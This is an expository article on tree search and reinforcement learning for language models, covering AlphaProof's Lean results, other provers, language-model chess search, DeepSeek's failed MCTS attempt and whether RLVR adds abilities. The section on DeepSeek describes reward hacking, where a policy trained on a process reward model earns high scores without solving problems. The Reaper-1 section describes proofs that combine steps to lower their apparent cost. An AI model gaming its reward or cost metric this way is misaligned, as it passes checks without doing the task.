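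Soon after DeepMind announced the system, but before it published the details, Jason Rute (2024) suggested in the online discussion *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* why this might help. Independent attempts share no information, and branches of a search tree share only their beginnings. But training changes the network itself, so a technique that works on one variant can become more likely in every later attempt.

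The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computation. The Olympiad set contains 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Putnam problems come from an undergraduate competition.

| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
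| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time training added about 15 percentage points to the longest search on the Olympiad problems and 17 on the Putnam problems, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computation. Between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours, each tenfold increase in search added 4 to 4.5 points. If that rate had continued, search alone would have solved about 56 percent of the Olympiad problems and 53 percent of the Putnam problems with 500 TPU-days. Gains from search usually shrink, so these estimates are probably too high. Without a comparison at equal computation, though, it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning.

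AlphaProof's results also depend heavily on the subject. With 500 TPU-days, it solved 75.7 percent of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 percent in algebra, but only 20.3 percent in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped the main training before the organizers released the 2024 IMO problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator handled three of the five correctly, the same three that AlphaProof later solved.

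Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. AlphaProof later solved three of these problems. It had eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers for one, 98 percent for another, and only 7 percent for the third, problem 6.

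AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time training. Only five contestants solved one of these, problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the combined score as 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Human contestants had only two sessions of four and a half hours, and AlphaProof had people to translate its problems into Lean, so the combined score is comparable to a contestant's only as a measure of which problems the systems could eventually solve.

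### Tree search or whole proofs

Other provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, write a complete proof at once and have Lean check it. They need no value estimate, and developers can train them by RLVR with Lean as the verifier. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to break theorems into subgoals, and Goedel-Prover-V2 corrects its own proofs.

In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected results for both kinds of prover and added results for their own prover, Reaper-1, a small language model trained with an AlphaProof-style search. The miniF2F and Putnam figures count problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, except for BFS-Prover-V2, whose result is cumulative.

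| Prover | Parameters | Method | miniF2F | Putnam, of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | Whole proofs | 76.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 75.6% | 9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | Whole proofs | 84.6% | 25 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | Whole proofs | 86.1% | – |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | Tree search | 82.4% | – |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion | Tree search | 79.9% | 21 |

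Reaper-1 outperformed the whole-proof prover of the same size, but the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover outperformed every tree-search prover in the table. The number of attempts is a poor measure of computation here, because one attempt by Reaper-1 is a search with up to 8,192 simulations, while one by a whole-proof prover is a single piece of text, which may include long reasoning.

AlphaProof is much stronger than all of these, but its advantage can't be credited to tree search alone, because it also trained on a far larger set of formal problems. Hubert and colleagues report that the best reported version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3 percent of their Putnam test problems, while AlphaProof solved 27.9 percent with two TPU-minutes. The miniF2F scores are not directly comparable, because DeepMind corrected faulty statements in its copy of the problems.

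### How much the search contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of Reaper-1 separately on the 244 miniF2F test problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 152 within 32 attempts, and afterwards it solved 195. Setting all the value estimates to 0 at test time lowered the total only to 193, though the proofs were about one step longer on average. Reducing each search from 8,192 simulations to 512 lowered the total to 188. Replacing the separate model that looks up useful Mathlib theorems lowered it to 185 or 165, depending on the replacement.

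By the end of training, the policy accounted for most of the performance in these tests. Value estimates may still have helped during training, because the policy learned from searches that used them. When Lample and colleagues removed the critic from training as well as testing, their results fell further.

Training also led Reaper-1 to write proofs with fewer but longer tactics. On 151 problems that three versions of the model all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Every tactic has a cost of 1, whatever its length, so the model could lower the apparent cost of a proof by combining several operations into one tactic. Some of the shorter proofs were more direct, but others probably moved work from the search into the tactics. Wang and colleagues suggest including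 execution time or text length in the cost. *LEVER* (2026) proposes a cost-aware search over AND/OR graphs.

### Longer proofs

*Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, keeps AlphaZero's combination of MCTS and a learned value estimate. One language model writes the tactics and estimates the values. It takes as input the current goals, the proof so far and a proof in ordinary language if there is one. Aristotle fills the gaps in a Lean file, and a separate reasoning process can use it to prove parts of a larger problem.

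A proof search can still get stuck on the central steps of a research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a test in which Aristotle was given two papers and the theorems to formalize. After 40 hours, it had left two gaps in the first paper, and those gaps contained the paper's deepest mathematics. After 24 hours, it had not proved the main theorem of the second. The LeanMarathon system completed both, although an earlier version of it had stalled on the first with 26 gaps. The system's own developers made this comparison, but it suggests that dividing a long project into manageable parts can matter as much as searching well within each part.

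Language models no longer need Lean for competition mathematics. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO problems with proofs in ordinary language. Google's Gemini had already reached gold-medal level on the same problems. A human or a learned model has to check such proofs, so they lack the guarantee that a Lean proof has.

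### Language models that search in chess

Board games have exact rules too, and language models can play them as text. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, MAV, on chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position and a move, MAV writes the new position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each legal move. In chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish.

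In *external search*, a separate program runs MCTS and calls MAV for every new position. MAV has no separate policy output, so the program turns MAV's value estimates into priors, giving most of the probability to the highest-rated moves and spreading the rest evenly. A good move that MAV underrates therefore gets both a low value and a low prior. In chess, MAV also replaces the program that applies the rules. In tests, it updated nearly all positions correctly, including 99.6 percent of artificial ones unlike any in normal games.

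| Chess player | Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| MAV alone | – | 2,923 |
| MAV with MCTS | 100 | 2,988 |
| MAV with MCTS | 500 | 3,131 |
| MAV with MCTS | 1,000 | 3,157 |
| MAV with MCTS | 2,000 | 3,209 |
| Stockfish, highest level | – | 3,474 |

With 2,000 simulations, search added 286 points. This gain is more reliable than the ratings, which Schultz and colleagues estimated from Stockfish's published ratings in fast games, even though MAV with search would be too slow to play at that speed. Search also helped in Connect Four and Hex, but the version without search used a cruder way of turning MAV's output into a score there, which may explain some of the difference.

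In *internal search*, the model writes out the search as text. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees with Stockfish evaluations into text and trained MAV to generate that text. The model evaluates the most promising moves, writes the positions they lead to, evaluates the replies and works back from those evaluations to choose a move. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after evaluating the replies it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move.

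The model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time, and its playing strength rose with the size of the tree. The largest tree tested considered four moves at each of two levels, or 20 positions after the current one, while the external search used up to 2,000 simulations. Schultz and colleagues also stopped internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. Ratings from these games are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

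Schultz and colleagues trained MAV on evaluations from existing game programs. Unlike AlphaZero, neither version learned from the moves that its own search found. The results show that a language model can guide a search, or learn to write one out, when a strong program supplies the training values.

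## Why the AlphaZero loop has been hard to repeat in language

Tree search has worked best for language models where Lean or the rules of a game check every step. The best-known attempt to run the whole AlphaZero loop on ordinary mathematical reasoning failed. DeepSeek made the attempt while developing DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

### DeepSeek's attempt

DeepSeek describes the attempt in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a search could treat each step as a move. It then used MCTS, guided by a value model trained beforehand, to search for answers to a collection of problems. It trained the policy and the value model on the resulting question-answer pairs and repeated the process.

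DeepSeek reported two difficulties in repeating the AlphaZero loop with language. There are far more possible texts than possible chess games, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations each position could have, and the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model that could judge single steps. Because the value model guided every step of the search, this made it hard to improve results from round to round. However, DeepSeek found that MCTS with an already trained value model can improve answers when the policy stays fixed.

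DeepSeek raises separate objections to process reward models. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. A policy trained against such a model also learns to earn high scores without solving the problem, known as *reward hacking*. DeepSeek still considers these models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

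DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show that these methods can't work. Its account of the tree search gives no model size, search budget or accuracy. DeepSeek also reports that early in development, reinforcement learning without search failed to improve models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on AIME problems, and succeeded only with models of 32 billion or more. If the tree search used one of the small models, its failure may have been due as much to the model as to the search.

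### What a Go-sized search would cost

For each move, AlphaGo Zero ran its network about 1,600 times. Suppose a text search also expands 1,600 positions per decision, and writes five candidate steps of 50 tokens at each. It then generates

1,600 × 5 × 50 = 400,000 tokens

to choose a single step. Every token takes one run of the language model, so this is 250 times as many runs as in Go, with a much larger network. An answer of 20 steps would take 8 million tokens.

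*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the model trained by RLVR alone, wrote 16 answers to each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for most of the training. The 16 answers together therefore took at most 524,288 tokens, not much more than the Go-sized search would take for one decision. Training used about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Running the Go-sized search at 20 steps in each answer would have taken about 43 trillion tokens, nearly three times the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model.

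Actual text searches are therefore much smaller. The largest token budget that Ugadiarov and colleagues tested on GSM8K was 18,000 per problem, less than 5 percent of the tokens needed for one Go-sized decision. APIVIS ran eight simulations per searched step. With so few simulations, visit counts are a poor training target, as the Gumbel experiments on board games showed. AlphaProof could run far more simulations because its network is small and its tactics are mostly short.

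### A large space and a few samples

Go is also too large to search exhaustively, so the size of the space can't be the whole explanation. A search only needs a good step among its candidates. If the policy writes a good step 10 percent of the time and the search is limited to five continuations per position, none of the five is good in 59 percent of positions, and more simulations don't help. This is probably why DeepSeek's limit on continuations led to poor solutions. AlphaProof avoids a fixed limit by sampling more tactics in states that it visits often.

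Candidates in language can also be less varied than they look, because two sentences can express the same idea, whereas two moves in Go lead to different positions. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three branches. A and B make the same substitution in different words and reach the same quadratic equation, while C uses another method. After eight visits to A and one each to B and C, UCT gives B and C the same exploration bonus, although the search has already explored B's idea eight times through A.

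Zhang and colleagues replaced the visit counts with learned estimates. Each time the search produces a piece of text, the program pairs the policy's internal activations with a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small added layer learns to predict the list. If the same activations occur n times, the best prediction is the average of n random lists. The mean square of its entries is about 1/n, so the inverse of that mean square estimates the count. Similar activations give similar predictions, so a visit to one piece of text also raises the estimated counts of others with similar activations.

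They also proved, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior idea appears in m equivalent wordings, a search with separate counts for each wording eventually loses m times as much reward to inferior choices as one with shared counts.

Compared with standard MCTS, using the learned counts in both training and search raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.37 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed and changed only the counts used at answer time, the gains were 3.79 and 2.71 points. That policy had been trained with the learned counts, so this comparison may favor them. All these gains are over another tree search, so they don't show that search beats ordinary sampling given the same amount of computation.

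### The selection rule

According to Tambde, in a passage that Feedbagel quotes, Finbarr Timbers argued that DeepSeek failed because it used UCT instead of PUCT as its selection rule. DeepSeek's own description doesn't name the rule.

UCT ignores the policy's probabilities, which is a serious handicap in Go. In a text search, the candidates are sampled from the policy, so they tend to include likely steps even without priors. AlphaProof uses PUCT with almost equal priors and still works well. PUCT isn't sufficient either, since AlphaZero-style search lost accuracy at large budgets in Ugadiarov and colleagues' tests and failed to beat GRPO in the APIVIS experiments.

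Replacing standard MCTS with Gumbel search helped in both cases, so the selection rule matters. The better rule was designed for short searches and is not the one AlphaGo used.

### A value model that has to keep up

DeepSeek's difficulties with the value model are consistent with most of the measurements described earlier. DeepSeek considers an unfinished answer a poor basis for predicting the result, because in long reasoning a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote before. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that critics ranked candidate steps little better than chance.

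Better training can partly fix this problem. DeepSeek found that PPO with the usual λ of 0.95 did much worse than GRPO on MATH problems, but did nearly as well with λ set to 1. The ByteDance researchers later beat GRPO with a better-trained critic. But search needs more accurate value estimates than training does.

The value model also has to change with the policy. AlphaGo Zero trained its policy and value outputs together in every batch, and its three-day run produced about 700 successive networks for testing, whereas AlphaMath ran three rounds of training. In APIVIS, Liu and colleagues froze the value model to keep the search stable, but they suggest checking its rankings during training and retraining it when the rankings stop improving. DeepSeek retrained its value model and found that hard too.

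Results with process reward models (PRMs) are no more encouraging. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its own PRM on 23 problems in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. According to a blog post, *I Spent $0.48 to Find Out When MCTS Actually Works* (2026), tree search used 11 times as many tokens as best-of-N with no gain in accuracy. With only 23 problems, the study could have missed a modest gain, but it is unlikely to have missed one large enough to justify the extra tokens.

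### An opponent of equal strength

DeepSeek's explanations leave out another difference, the source of the training problems. In self-play, both players use the same network, so each wins about half the games at any skill level. As the network improves, so does its opponent, so playing against it poses harder problems and the results remain informative.

A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust in this way. GRPO learns from a group of answers only if some are right and some wrong. For a success rate p and 16 answers, the chance of this is

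1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and is trained only by comparing the results of 16 independent attempts. It can learn from the problem only if the attempts include both a success and a failure. The chance of that is over 99.9 percent at p = 0.5, about 15 percent at p = 0.99 or 0.01, and only 1.6 percent at p = 0.001. The model therefore learns little from problems it has mastered and almost nothing from those far beyond its ability.

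Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured how a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as training repeats it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH training problems for 20 passes, with eight answers per problem. The share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, but accuracy on new problems stayed at around 72 percent.

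Even the best search would eventually run out of useful problems in a fixed set. A model could write new ones, but a verifier that compares final answers can't grade them without the right answers. Lean can check a proof of any statement, so AlphaProof could train on millions of problems translated into Lean and on variants of a problem it had failed to solve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) accordingly treats generating new tasks as a separate advance from automatic rewards.

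### Search within a single text

The tree search failed, but DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from its base model, without human-written solutions. It rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and used no learned reward model. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent with majority voting.

R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training because the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one example, when asked to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x, it squared both sides twice, arrived at a fourth-degree equation, then started again from the original. R1-Zero did within one text what a tree search would have done by returning to the root and opening another branch. DeepSeek calls such behavior *in-context search*.

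This avoids several of the difficulties above. Nobody has to define a step or limit the number of branches. The policy itself chooses when to abandon an approach, so it needs no separate value model, although its choices can also be wrong. A later attempt can also use the results of an earlier one, because all the text remains available, which isn't the case across separate branches of a tree.

A single text also has disadvantages, because the model has to write its attempts one after another and dead ends remain in the text. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) argue in *TSLM* that sequential generation can't separate irrelevant attempts from useful ones. They instead trained a model on complete search trees, including failed branches, with special markers that show where paths branch. The model can then expand several paths without rewriting their shared beginning.

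Researchers had earlier taught models to search in text by showing them examples. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) trained a model on text records of searches run by conventional programs. After three rounds of expert iteration on its own successful searches, the model solved about 5 percent more of the test problems. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no such examples, but DeepSeek notes that the base model's pre-training data contained a good deal of reasoning, including other models' answers that people had posted online.

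### Sampling as a shallow search

RLVR without tree search still resembles the AlphaZero loop. When the model writes 16 answers and a verifier grades them, they form a tree one level deep, with the problem at the root and the finished answers as leaves. Training the model to imitate the right answers is expert iteration with best-of-16 as the expert.

GRPO moves the policy only part of the way towards this expert. If it doubled the weight of every right answer, a success rate of 20 percent would rise to 33 percent, because 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3. This is the same kind of reweighting that guarantees policy improvement, and the values are exact to the extent that the verifier is reliable. A tree search over reasoning steps looks for improvements at many points in an answer, but it relies on value estimates that may be wrong. RLVR may succeed partly because it replaces this deeper search with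 a shallow one whose values are reliable.

The shallow search doesn't show which step of an answer was good, and a model trained on its results can't learn to produce a right answer that never appears among the samples. A deeper search could in principle find such answers, so it matters whether a model learns anything new from RLVR.

### Does RLVR add abilities?

Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, so its pass@1 is 10 percent and its pass@64 is 99.9 percent. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to 0 on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@64 falls to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

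In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models trained by RLVR. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that pass@1 often improved, while pass@k for large k did not rise and sometimes fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR does not extend reasoning beyond what the base model can already do.

Several later tests had similar results. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat its starting model when both had few attempts but fell behind when they had more, in tests of up to 1,024 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports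 that trained models did clearly better at factual recall with up to 64 attempts, but that their advantage narrowed towards 256, which suggests that training made known facts easier to retrieve.

Chen and colleagues explain why pass@k can fall even if a model learns something new. A problem's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a small increase in p raises it by about k · (1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. If one of eight answers is right, p is about 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise it, but still makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@k on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs of their training run, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

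They also looked for new abilities directly. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. They also trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, so the training could only make wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 0.1 percent would have a 77 percent chance of failing every attempt.

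Results also depend on what is rewarded. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model had about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a target solution. Rewarding only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 percent. That is a large practical improvement, even though it isn't a new ability by the pass@k standard, since the base model would have a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

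The evidence for new abilities is clearer for models that act over several turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained with GRPO, PPO or a third algorithm all stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

Studies of the models' internal activations also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives, but not how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. Both can be right, because a model could develop such features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

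Almost any text has some probability under the base model, so the difference between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones is partly a matter of degree. AlphaZero's random starting network also gave every good move some probability, but its improvements built on one another over millions of games. In language models, the training described by Yue and colleagues can hinder this accumulation. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts and search are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally, which are the ones it can lose the ability to solve during training. AlphaGo's search also played better with the more varied policy trained on human games.

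All of this evidence comes from published work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough about how they train their leading language models to show whether they use tree search. The fact that a model checks its work and backtracks doesn't show it either, since R1-Zero learned to do both without tree search.
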